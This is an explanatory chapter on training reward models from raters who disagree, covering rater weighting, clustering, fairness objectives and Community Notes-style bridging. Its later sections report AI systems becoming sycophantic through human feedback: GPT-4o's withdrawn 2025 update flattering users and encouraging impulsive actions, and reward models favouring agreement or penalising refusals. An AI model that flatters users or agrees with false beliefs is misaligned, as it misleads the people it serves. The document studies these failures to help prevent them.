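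A developer can look for signs that pooled raters judge differently without knowing who the raters are. One sign is a gap between the model's predictions and the raters' actual choices. In the three-answer example, the model predicts that A beats B 37% of the time, but the real figure is 55%. Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for another sign by building a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, not a single score. In one version, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness judgments and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness judgments, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The drop showed that the raters had followed different instructions, even though the model had no labels for those instructions.

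However, a pooled model can fit the data perfectly and still miss the best answer. This happens in the example where 19% of users love answer A, because every pair splits evenly and the model fits the data by giving every answer the same score. To detect this, the developer would need at least two comparisons from the same person and a record that links them.

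## When should raters be weighted or clustered instead?

A developer who records who made each judgment can give some raters more weight than others, or sort raters into groups and train a reward model for each. Weights work well when comparisons have a right answer, or when the developer knows whom the model should serve. Clustering is worthwhile if raters fall into a few distinct groups and every group supplies many comparisons. Experiments from 2026 do not yet show that people who rate AI answers form such groups.

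### Weights that treat disagreement as error

The standard way to estimate how reliable raters are comes from Dawid and Skene, who developed it in 1979 to combine doctors' assessments of patients. It assumes that every item has one true label. For comparisons, a simple version works like this:

1. For each comparison, take the share of raters who chose A as the probability that A is the right choice.
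2. Estimate each rater's accuracy as the average probability that their choices were right.
3. Recalculate the probability for each comparison, giving accurate raters more say.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana's estimated accuracy is 90%, and Ben's and Chloe's are 60%. Ana chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is right, the probability of these three choices is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A is therefore four times as likely as B to be right, and Ana outvotes the other two. This amounts to weighting each vote by ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.2 for Ana and 0.4 for each of the others. The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true label, which helps when a moderator misses many harmful answers but rarely flags a safe one.

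*Inferring object rankings based on noisy pairwise comparisons from multiple annotators* (2016) extends this idea to pairs and uses item features, but still assumes each pair has a true order.

This assumption causes trouble when raters differ in taste. Suppose 100 raters judge the same 100 comparisons and all agree on 60. On the other 40, 70 raters always choose the shorter answer and 30 always choose the longer one. After two rounds, the program estimates the accuracy of the 70 at almost 100% and that of the 30 at 60%. If it caps accuracy at 99%, a vote from the larger group counts about 11 times as much as one from the smaller group. Yet the 30 made no mistakes and would give the same answers if asked again.

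### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

The weight can also be negative. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) train a reward model for robots while estimating a trust value α between −1 and 1 for each expert. This value replaces the reliability number β in the Bradley–Terry formula. If an expert with α = 1 would choose A 73% of the time, one with α = 0 would choose it half the time, and one with α = −1 would choose it 27% of the time. The model learns almost nothing from an expert with α near 0, but it learns from one with negative α by reversing their choices.

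Reversing the sign of every score and every trust value in the formula leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an exactly backwards reward model fits the data just as well. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by setting all scores to zero at the start. The first training step then counts every expert equally, so the majority determines which sign the model learns.

In tests on simulated experts, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs with three reliable experts and one reversed expert, who tended to choose the worse option. It never did with one reliable expert and three reversed ones. Across all mixes of ten experts in which reliable experts outnumbered reversed ones, it succeeded about 99% of the time, but only about 57% when the scores started from large random values. On simulated robot tasks with a reliable majority, the method produced better behaviour than training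 that treated all experts as equally reliable.

But an expert who misleads the model and a rater with the opposite taste produce the same data. If most raters like short answers and Cal likes long ones, his trust value becomes negative, and each of his judgments pushes the model further toward short answers. Reversing Cal's ratings helped predict Ana's, but it is the wrong thing to do if Cal will also use the system.

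### Weights for a particular person or group

A developer who wants to predict Ana can weight raters by how similar they are to her. The reward model then minimises:

Σ over raters (similarity to Ana × loss on that rater's comparisons)

Here a rater's weight depends on whose preferences the model is meant to predict, so a low weight doesn't imply that the rater is careless. Chloe may get almost no weight in a model for Ana and full weight in a model for Dev. The target can also be a group, such as nurses or the users of a particular product.

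Unequal weights make a dataset less informative. The effective sample size measures the loss:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose ten of 100 raters resemble Ana and get a weight of 1, while the other 90 get 0.1. The weights add up to 19 and their squares to 10.9, so the effective sample size is 19² / 10.9, or about 33 raters. The maximum standard error of a vote share rises from 5 percentage points to 8.7. In return, the ten similar raters supply 53% of the total weight instead of 10%. Cutting the others' weight to 0.01 would raise that share to 92% but leave an effective sample of only 12. The formula covers only sampling error, so it doesn't measure whether those ten people really resemble Ana.

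Weights can also be based on how much each comparison helps on a target set, rather than on similarity between raters. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, using 155,577 comparisons from users of Chatbot Arena. One of their targets was a set of comparisons on science, maths and coding. All weights start at 1. The program trains a reward model, measures its loss on the target set, and calculates how a small change in each weight would have affected that loss. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, without letting any fall below zero, and repeats the process.

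On target comparisons that the program had not used, the loss fell from 0.663 to 0.557. The starting loss was only slightly better than the 0.693 produced by giving every answer a 50% chance. The typical probability that the model gave to the preferred answer rose from about 52% to 57%.

The weights also protected the model from bad data. When Driss and colleagues mixed in comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, weighting restored the lost performance in almost all cases. Adding 110,000 judgments by Gemini 3 Flash to 45,000 human ones improved the model only when the judgments were weighted. The target set can be small. When the number of science, maths and coding comparisons was fixed, setting aside 250 of them as the target and training on the rest worked better than training on all of them.

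Calculating the weights requires many training runs, but a developer can use a small model for them. Weights calculated with a 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved models with up to 7 billion parameters. A simple rule that predicts the weight from the text alone worked on unseen comparisons, but it ignores who made the judgment. The weighting procedure could use one group's judgments as its target, but the researchers did not test this.

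### Sorting raters into clusters

Weights need a target. If a developer has many raters and no particular person in mind, clustering can suggest which groups to serve.

The simplest method is k-means, which groups raters whose vectors are close together. It picks k starting points, assigns each rater to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its raters, and repeats the last two steps until no rater changes group. Suppose four raters have weights for brevity of 2.0, 1.6, 0.2 and 0, and the starting points are 2.0 and 1.6. At first only one rater belongs to the point at 2.0, and the average of the other three is 0.6. The rater at 1.6 is now closer to 2.0 than to 0.6, so that rater switches groups. The points move to 1.8 and 0.1, and the groups stop changing.

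K-means depends on the scale of the vectors, which can be arbitrary, as in the example where dividing the brevity feature by 10 made Ana and Chloe look more alike. It also treats a vector fitted to five judgments as just as certain as one fitted to 500.

An alternative avoids these problems by grouping raters according to how well a reward model predicts their choices. The program puts raters into k groups at random and trains a reward model on each group's comparisons. It then moves each rater to the group whose model gives their choices the highest probability, retrains the models, and repeats. Raters don't need to have judged the same comparisons, because the models take the text as input. The result can depend on the initial random grouping, so a developer should run the program several times and keep the best fit.

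A mixture model is a softer version that gives each rater a probability of belonging to each group:

P(group | choices) ∝ size of group × P(choices | group's reward model)

Suppose Eve belongs to a group that makes up 4% of raters. Her group's model typically gives each of her choices a probability of 0.7, while the model for a group with 60% of raters gives each 0.6. After ten choices, the evidence favours her group by (0.7 / 0.6)¹⁰, or about 4.7 to 1. But the other group is 15 times larger, so if these are the only two candidates, Eve has a 24% chance of being in the small group. After 50 choices, the chance is over 99%. Members of small groups must therefore make more judgments before the program can place them correctly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes versions of DPO that infer groups in this way while training a separate AI system for each.

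Some models with several reward functions don't cluster raters. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines four reward models for robot behaviour, using weights set by a separate network. It adds a penalty for uneven use of the four, because otherwise one can end up with most of the weight. The method had the best average score in each of three sets of tasks. But the weights depend only on the robot's behaviour, so this is a more flexible pooled model that still makes the same prediction for two people with opposite tastes.

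### How many clusters?

More clusters always fit the training data at least as well, so a developer should choose the number by how well it predicts judgments that the program has not seen. One way is to hide a fifth of each rater's comparisons, fit the model with one cluster, two clusters and so on, and calculate the average loss on the hidden comparisons. In this invented example, three clusters do best:

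| Clusters | Loss on training comparisons | Loss on hidden comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The test must include a single cluster, which is the pooled model. If the gap between two and three clusters is within sampling error, two is the safer choice. A model with continuous rater vectors is also worth testing. If tastes vary gradually from person to person, the boundaries between clusters are arbitrary, and the vectors should predict better. Another option is to estimate the number of groups along with the groups themselves. *Modeling Preferences* (2023) does this with a Bayesian mixture that combines rankings and ratings, and one of its examples is a survey of Japanese adults' sushi preferences.

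Even if clusters predict preferences well, a new sample of comparisons might group the raters differently. To check, a developer can split each rater's comparisons into two halves and cluster the raters separately on each half. Cluster names are arbitrary, so the two clusterings are usually compared by looking at pairs of raters. The Rand index is the share of pairs that are together in both clusterings or apart in both. The adjusted Rand index corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, so identical clusterings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0.

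Small clusters are a problem even when stable, because they provide little data for training and testing. Suppose 100 raters judge 50 comparisons each and fall into clusters of 60, 20, 10, 6 and 4. The pooled model can use all 5,000 comparisons, but the clusters have only 3,000, 1,000, 500, 300 and 200. If the developer holds out a fifth of the smallest cluster's data, 160 comparisons remain for training and 40 for testing. An accuracy of 70% on those 40 would have a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points, so the developer could hardly tell whether the cluster's own model beat the pooled one. Getting 1,000 comparisons for this cluster would take 250 from each of its four members or five times as many raters. A remedy that needs less data is to start from the pooled model and adjust it only slightly for each cluster, which is a form of shrinkage.

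### When can the groups be recovered at all?

Without rater identities, even unlimited data may not be enough to identify the different types of rater. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) report that pairwise choices cannot identify these types and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. They credit Qin and colleagues, but the result matches a proof by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, first posted in 2024.

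A small example shows the problem. Here are two populations that rank the same three answers:

| Population | Half of the raters | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | C, B, A |
| 2 | B, A, C | C, A, B |

In both populations, every pair of answers splits the raters 50–50, so anonymous comparisons produce the same data. A single ranking of all three answers is enough to tell the populations apart, because every rater in population 1 ranks B in the middle and every rater in population 2 ranks A there.

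Rater identities can distinguish the two populations without rankings. Everyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C in population 1, but nobody does in population 2, and two linked comparisons from each person are enough to show this. The survey's requirement for rankings therefore applies to anonymous choices, not to a dataset with rater IDs and several judgments from each person. Shirali and colleagues found that even minimal information about raters can improve training.

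Separating raters into many groups takes more judgments than showing that they differ. If the only data are repeats of one comparison, recovering K groups takes at least 2K − 1 judgments per rater, by a standard result on mixtures. Five groups would therefore take at least nine. Fewer judgments are usually enough when the comparisons vary.

Before looking for groups, a developer also needs to know that the disagreement is stable, which takes repeated judgments. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, point out that raters may also have no preference but have to choose an answer anyway. An even split between A and B could therefore have any of these causes:

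| Cause of the even split | How often raters repeat their choice | Share who say "no preference" if they can |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's choice varies at random | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 100% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 100% |

The developer should average out random variation, personalise for lasting disagreement, and collect better information where nobody has a preference. Saravanan and colleagues show that distinguishing these three cases requires both repeated comparisons and a "no preference" option, though they tested their method only on simulated data. Repeated comparisons measure how much lasting disagreement there is, but they don't show whether it comes from a few groups or from a continuous range of tastes.

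### What clustering experiments found in 2026

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, clustered 60 simulated raters who had made 971 comparisons. The raters came in three groups of 20, which preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and followed that preference 80% to 85% of the time. To describe each rater, the researchers averaged the text embeddings of the answers that the rater had preferred and added the answers' length. They then ran k-means and trained a separate reward model for each cluster:

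| Group | Pooled model | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Mode 0 | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Mode 1 | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Mode 2 | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The clusters matched the true groups only partly, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.443. If this covers all 60 raters, putting 16 of the 20 raters from each group in the right cluster and spreading the rest evenly would give a similar score. The two groupings would agree on 76.9% of pairs, compared with 56.3% by chance, for an index of (0.769 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563), or 0.47. But finding one group perfectly and mixing up the other two at random would score about 0.48, so the index alone doesn't show whether every group was found roughly or one group was missed entirely.

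Gopinadh and colleagues chose three clusters using the silhouette score, which compares a rater's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the nearest other one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and theirs was only 0.199. It can't be calculated for a single cluster, so it couldn't have shown that clustering was unnecessary.

The gain of 21 percentage points looks large partly because the pooled model did no better than chance. The test used roughly 240 comparisons from a quarter of the raters, so the overall accuracy is uncertain by about 6 points either way. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 15.9 points to 9.6, but with about 80 comparisons per group, that change could easily be due to chance. The researchers call Mode 1 the majority and attribute its advantage to its size, although all three groups had 20 raters. They also don't report whether they tested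 the models on different judgments from the ones they used to assign the test raters to clusters.

With human raters, the gains were much smaller. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) used 21 people's judgments of Reddit summaries. The paper describes a method that alternates between training and assignment, but its experiment fitted a vector for each rater and then split the raters into two groups by their vectors. The pooled model was right 52.1% of the time, and the two group models 53.2% and 52.7%. All three were barely better than guessing, so they had learned little that could be personalised. The comparison also lacks the pooled model's accuracy on each group, and one group may have been easier to predict.

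The groups themselves may be noise. The vectors used for the split have 16 numbers each, and the most extreme similarities Shashidhar and colleagues mention between them are 0.45 and −0.38, on a scale from −1 to 1. Among 21 random vectors of that length, about 15 of the 210 pairs would have a similarity above 0.45 or below −0.45. A test on two halves of the data would show whether the groups were stable, but the researchers don't report one.

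### Whom should the model serve?

Finding groups doesn't settle what to do with them. Suppose that 80% of raters belong to one group and 20% to another, and the developer knows how much each group values three answers:

| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average | Largest shortfall from a group's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.20 |
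| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If each group has its own model, the larger group gets A and the smaller one gets C, for an average of 0.91. This is the best result for both groups, but the system has to know which group a user belongs to. The developer must also maintain several models, and users may see only answers that confirm their existing views.

If everyone must get the same answer, A has the highest average value. C is best for the worst-off group, which is the objective Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. This objective protects small groups, but here C gives the smaller group 0.05 more than B would and the larger group 0.25 less. Chidambaram and colleagues instead minimise the largest gap between what a group gets and the most it could have got, which leads to B. The slides for Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* describe choices like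 this as value choices about fairness, and more data would not settle them.

In practice, the developer has reward scores instead of true values, and scores from different groups are not directly comparable. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores changes none of its predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. Measuring shortfalls removes this problem, but the scores can still differ in scale, because a group whose members choose more consistently gets larger gaps between its scores. The worst-off group may also be the smallest cluster, whose scores are the least certain, or a cluster of careless raters whom no answer would satisfy.

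Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, aim for a Pareto improvement, which helps at least one group and harms none. They train one reward model on everyone and adjust a copy of it for each minority group. A final model then learns to match the predictions of the right group's model for each training comparison, using the rater's ID and past judgments. The groups must be known during training but not afterwards. The researchers tested this on PersonalLLM and on DSP, a dataset in which groups prefer different styles of answer:

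| Method | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| P-RLHF, a personalised model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Reweighting | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Most of the minority's gain over the ordinary model comes from personalisation without any special treatment of groups. PAFO adds about 5 points more. Reweighting is simpler than PAFO and achieves more than half of this extra gain, but on DSP its predictions for the majority are 2 points worse than P-RLHF's.

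### An ensemble that needs no groups

A developer can also represent disagreement without finding out who disagrees. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models and give each one a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the total weight of the models that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. If 70% of raters prefer A, for example, those models should have 70% of the weight. A developer can then use each reward model to train a separate AI system, and could show users several answers, let them pick a system, or choose a system at random according to the weights.

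The program builds the set one model at a time. Suppose the first model ranks A above B on a pair where 70% of raters prefer A. On its own, it overstates support for A by 30 percentage points, so training pushes the next model towards B on that pair. The program then recalculates all the weights and continues with the largest remaining errors.

Halpern and colleagues proved that finding a perfectly calibrated set of models is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt, but that a small set can come close. If a developer could copy the preferences of k randomly chosen raters, the average squared error would be at most 1 / (4k). With 25 models, that is at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. They also proved that a developer can remove models with extreme preferences without losing much calibration.

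On four datasets with several judgments per comparison, sets of two to four models were better calibrated on new prompts than any single model that predicts the same choice for everyone. Such a model is a weak baseline because, when raters split 70–30 for A over B, it must predict either 100% or 0% for A. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% by scoring A about 0.85 higher than B. The set's advantage is that its members represent different preferences, so they can produce different answers.

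The method doesn't try to recover the true groups, and a perfectly calibrated set of models can fail to match them. In the example with two populations, a set with one model that ranks the answers B, A, C and another that ranks them C, A, B is perfectly calibrated for both populations. If the raters come from population 1, half of them like A best, but neither model ranks A first. Calibration also counts accidental votes as real preferences. If 10% of raters pick the worse answer by accident on every pair, a calibrated set must give 10% of its weight to models that prefer worse answers.

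## What happens when raters' taste differs from the intended values?

One rater's judgments predict another's equally well whether the two share a mistake or a sound standard. A reward model trained on those judgments can learn either one, and the judgments alone aren't enough to tell which. There is good evidence that real raters sometimes depart from the intended values. The remedies all need information or assumptions from outside the ratings.

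### Seven raters who like flattery

Suppose people ask an AI system for feedback on their business plans, and ten raters compare pairs of answers. In each pair, answer A praises the plan and answer B points out a serious flaw. The developer wants the system to point out flaws, but seven raters always choose A and three always choose B.

Rater similarity predicts all ten raters' preferences perfectly, because each rater has at least two others who always agree with them. A pooled model fits best when it scores A 0.85 higher than B, which matches the 70% vote for A.

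A less accurate reward model might barely notice flattery and score A only 0.3 higher. To see what each model would do in training, take the idealised formula that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(strength × score)

If the system starts by flattering half of the time and the training strength is 5, the results are:

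| Reward model | A's lead over B | Loss on the raters' choices | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | 0.30 | 0.644 | 82% |
| Best pooled fit | 0.85 | 0.611 | 99% |

The model that predicts the raters better produces the more flattering system. A reward model personalised to one of the seven would produce an even more flattering one, because it would predict with near certainty that this person prefers praise.

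Now suppose that seven raters always choose the answer that points out the flaw, and three prefer praise. The pattern of who agrees with whom is exactly the same, although the majority is now right. A rater's score for an answer can be written as:

score = intended value + shared bias + personal taste + noise

The predicted choices depend only on the sum of the intended value and the raters' shared bias, so moving any amount from one to the other changes none of them. Collecting more judgments or hiring more raters of the same kind doesn't help separate the two. A program that reads the answers can learn that raters reward praise without learning whether they should. If all ten raters liked flattery, the developer would see no disagreement that might reveal the problem.

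### What would break the argument?

The argument fails if raters make mistakes independently, because a large majority is then nearly always right. Reliability weights depend on that independence. But if 70% of raters like flattery, the majority of 25 randomly chosen raters will prefer the flattering answer 98% of the time.

Known answers also break it. Suppose a developer has some comparisons in which an expert has established which answer is correct. When the correct answer also agrees with the user, raters choose it 95% of the time. When the incorrect answer agrees with the user, they choose the correct one only 40% of the time. If correctness adds *a* to an answer's score and agreement adds *b*, then:

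- a + b = ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94
- a − b = ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41

The solution is a = 1.27 and b = 1.67, so these raters care about agreement more than correctness. Subtracting 1.67 from the score of every answer that agrees with the user would give the correct answer a 78% chance of winning, whatever the user believes. To apply this correction to questions without known answers, the developer has to assume that raters favor agreement just as strongly on those questions.

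Without knowing which answers are correct, a developer can test whether raters favor answers that agree with the user. Raters could judge the same two answers for a user who says they believe a claim and for one who says they doubt it. If their choices follow the user's belief, they can't be judging accuracy alone. But this shows a problem only if the developer has already decided that agreeing with the user isn't a goal.

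### How often do reward models favour agreement?

Sycophancy means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues tested for it by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and publicly available reward models scored them all. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

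The researchers then had a system write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made sycophancy more common on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common on the others.

The reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, so human feedback often pushes towards accuracy. Some of the 30% to 40% may also reflect the reward models' inability to identify the right answer instead of raters' taste. An analysis by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, gives more direct evidence. It found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

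A reward model may not favour agreement even when raters prefer it in most comparisons. Shapira and colleagues proved that, when the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters, the result depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer agreement, not on the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose one agreeing answer is compared with ten equally common corrections. Raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but to the tenth, which is exceptionally clear, only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.1, so the reward model scores corrections slightly higher on average.

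The effect of training also depends on the starting system. Shapira and colleagues note that training has almost no effect on sycophancy if the system is already confident in the right answer, but this holds only if training is weak enough. In the business-plan example, a system that flatters 1% of the time before training would flatter 2% of the time after training at strength 1, but 41% at strength 5.

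### What do raters vote for?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for raters' tastes without deciding in advance which ones to test. Their method has three steps:

1. A program represents each answer as a text embedding and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses a long list of numbers through a few active features, then describes the difference. The researchers used 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for a typical pair.
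2. A language model reads five pairs on which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers. The researchers keep the feature only if that description helps another model identify it in new pairs.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

A prediction based only on these features achieved 67% of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. Some of the effects were large:

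| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

Users of LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena) vote between answers to their own prompts. The researchers read the pairs with the strongest refusal feature and found answers that rightly refused harmful requests but often lost the vote to unsafe ones. The paid raters behind HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, tended to prefer refusals over unsafe answers.

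This taste carries over into reward models. Movva and colleagues trained one on LMArena votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where it scored 8.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the votes on the 1,000 comparisons with the strongest refusal feature and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on other skills.

Reversing the votes made the model worse at predicting what LMArena users choose on those comparisons, but brought it closer to what the researchers wanted. Nothing in the votes indicated that they should be reversed, so the researchers had to read the examples and decide that the users were wrong.

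Readable features can also mislead. Movva and colleagues concluded that raters disliked the topic of sustainability because it was irrelevant to their questions. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

The researchers also gave each rater in the Community Alignment dataset a personal weight for each feature:

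P(rater u prefers A) = σ(constant + β_u × feature difference + γ × length difference)

*Predicting Rater Preferences from Rater Similarity in Preference Learning* assumes that raters' feature weights β_u vary around a population mean, and uses the standard deviation of each feature's weight to measure how subjective that feature is. A preference for paragraphs over bulleted lists was the most subjective, with a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.22 for the next feature. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

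Movva and colleagues then personalised only the weight on paragraphs. They fitted common weights to the judgments of less active raters, then adjusted the paragraph weight for each of the other raters using up to 16 of that rater's conversations. This raised the measure of ranking accuracy by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer choose which tastes to follow. Fitting a whole reward model to one person can make it less accurate at scoring safety, whereas adjusting only the paragraph weight leaves the weight on refusals unchanged.

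### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes, including ones to memory and the use of newer data. In its early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this feedback had probably amplified the problem. The company didn't publish a test that removed only the thumbs signal, so it's unknown how much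 that signal contributed.

The A/B tests before release could reward flattery just as the training signal did. These tests give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions, in this case through thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

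ChatGPT users also rate answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues suspect this makes sycophancy worse, because a rater who holds a mistaken belief will prefer the answer that repeats it. They suggest having different people write the prompts and judge the answers, but they haven't tested this. Separating the roles wouldn't help with misconceptions that both people share, or with raters who find agreeable answers more polite.

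### Can expert-checked answers reveal the bias?

Comparisons with known answers are the most direct way to detect a shared mistake, and the developer needs fairly few of them. If raters choose the wrong but flattering answer in 70 of 100 independent comparisons, they are clearly doing worse than guessing.

Correcting the mistake is harder. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They prove that the right penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while otherwise changing the trained system as little as possible. In the business-plan example, a penalty of 0.85 would return flattery to its starting rate of 50%, but not below it.

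The penalty requires a program that detects agreement, and someone must decide which beliefs are false. A user can imply a belief without stating it, and it is often unclear whether a response is neutral or mildly endorses the belief. The AI system may also learn to flatter in ways the detector misses.

For maths or code, a proof checker or software test can replace the raters, and the developer can fix a checker that rewards wrong answers. Feedback on a poem or advice about a divorce has no equivalent check, and experts on such matters may share tastes of their own. A reward model could also learn to be accurate on the kinds of question that experts check but remain sycophantic on the rest.

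### Choosing raters who agree with the developer

When OpenAI built InstructGPT, it tried to select raters whose judgments were close to the intended values. The researchers ranked some answers and flagged sensitive content themselves, then gave candidates the same tasks and favored those who agreed with them. The later evaluation included some unscreened raters, who also preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's. This suggests that the system hadn't just learned the selected raters' quirks, but the same contractors supplied both groups.

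Screening removes only the differences that the trial tests. Suppose a trial has 20 comparisons, 5 of which set flattery against accuracy. A candidate who chooses flattery in all 5 but agrees with the developer on the rest scores 75%. If the pass mark is 75%, the developer hires this candidate.

Screening raters for agreement with the researchers can also replace one group's taste with another's. Suppose the researchers and half of the candidates prefer long answers for no good reason. If 90% of the people hired share this taste, two raters will agree on answers that differ only in length 82% of the time, up from 50% among the candidates. Agreement rises only because more raters share the researchers' bias.

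### Asking again after more information

A rater who praised a business plan may change their mind after learning about a flaw in it. Asking the rater again can therefore separate some mistakes from lasting preferences.

Giving people more information can change their judgments. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, studied a Twitter system in which users wrote short notes to correct misleading posts. They randomly showed people a post either alone or with a note. In the April 2022 survey, people who saw a note were about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, and 44% of them strongly disagreed with it, compared with 29% of those who saw the post alone.

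But the notes had no significant effect on whether people called the post accurate. The researchers speculate that some people accepted the factual correction but still felt the post expressed a larger truth. If raters of AI answers think the same way, the effect of new information will depend on whether the developer asks which answer is correct or which is better.

The developer also needs a control group of raters who judge the answers again without new information. In the ChatGPT study that repeated comparisons after three days, participants kept their original choice only 68% of the time, so some raters would change their choices even if they learned nothing new. A one-sided selection of information could also move raters towards the developer's opinion. And a rater who knows about the flaw may still prefer praise, because they disagree with the developer about what a good answer is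 rather than being mistaken about the plan.

Another option is to wait longer before asking for ratings. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A person whose business fails has better evidence about the advice than they had on the day they received it. But many users never learn whether an answer was wrong, and a flattering system may keep them satisfied for a long time.

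### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Birdwatch, later renamed Community Notes, uses rater similarity in the opposite way from a recommender system. It estimates how far each person's viewpoint explains their ratings, then discards that part and keeps what is left. Its model is the matrix factorisation formula used for films:

rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". μ is the overall average, i_u is the rater's leniency, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. A film service would use the whole formula to predict what each person wants. Community Notes uses only i_n, the note's intercept, which is high when people with different viewpoints all find the note helpful.

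In this invented example, 90 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, the overall average is 0.4, and the penalties on large values are left out:

| Note | Helpful votes from the 90 | Helpful votes from the 10 | All helpful votes | Note's intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 95% | 5% | 86% | 0.1 |
| Q | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.4 |

An ordinary vote ranks P first, but the model attributes P's popularity to its viewpoint and gives Q the higher intercept. In the 2022 version, a note needed an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear publicly. The designers penalized intercepts five times as strongly as viewpoints so that the model would explain as much as possible by viewpoint before using intercepts.

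In the December 2021 survey, notes chosen by the model made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for notes chosen by an 84% majority. The researchers, who worked at Twitter, used this survey to choose between algorithms, so the 41% may be too optimistic. In a separate April survey of the chosen algorithm, the reduction was 26%.

Other companies have since copied the idea. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, describes a system for Facebook, Instagram and Threads that publishes a note only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. The system identifies those people only from their past ratings. It operates in the United States, and Meta is testing it in 16 Latin American countries.

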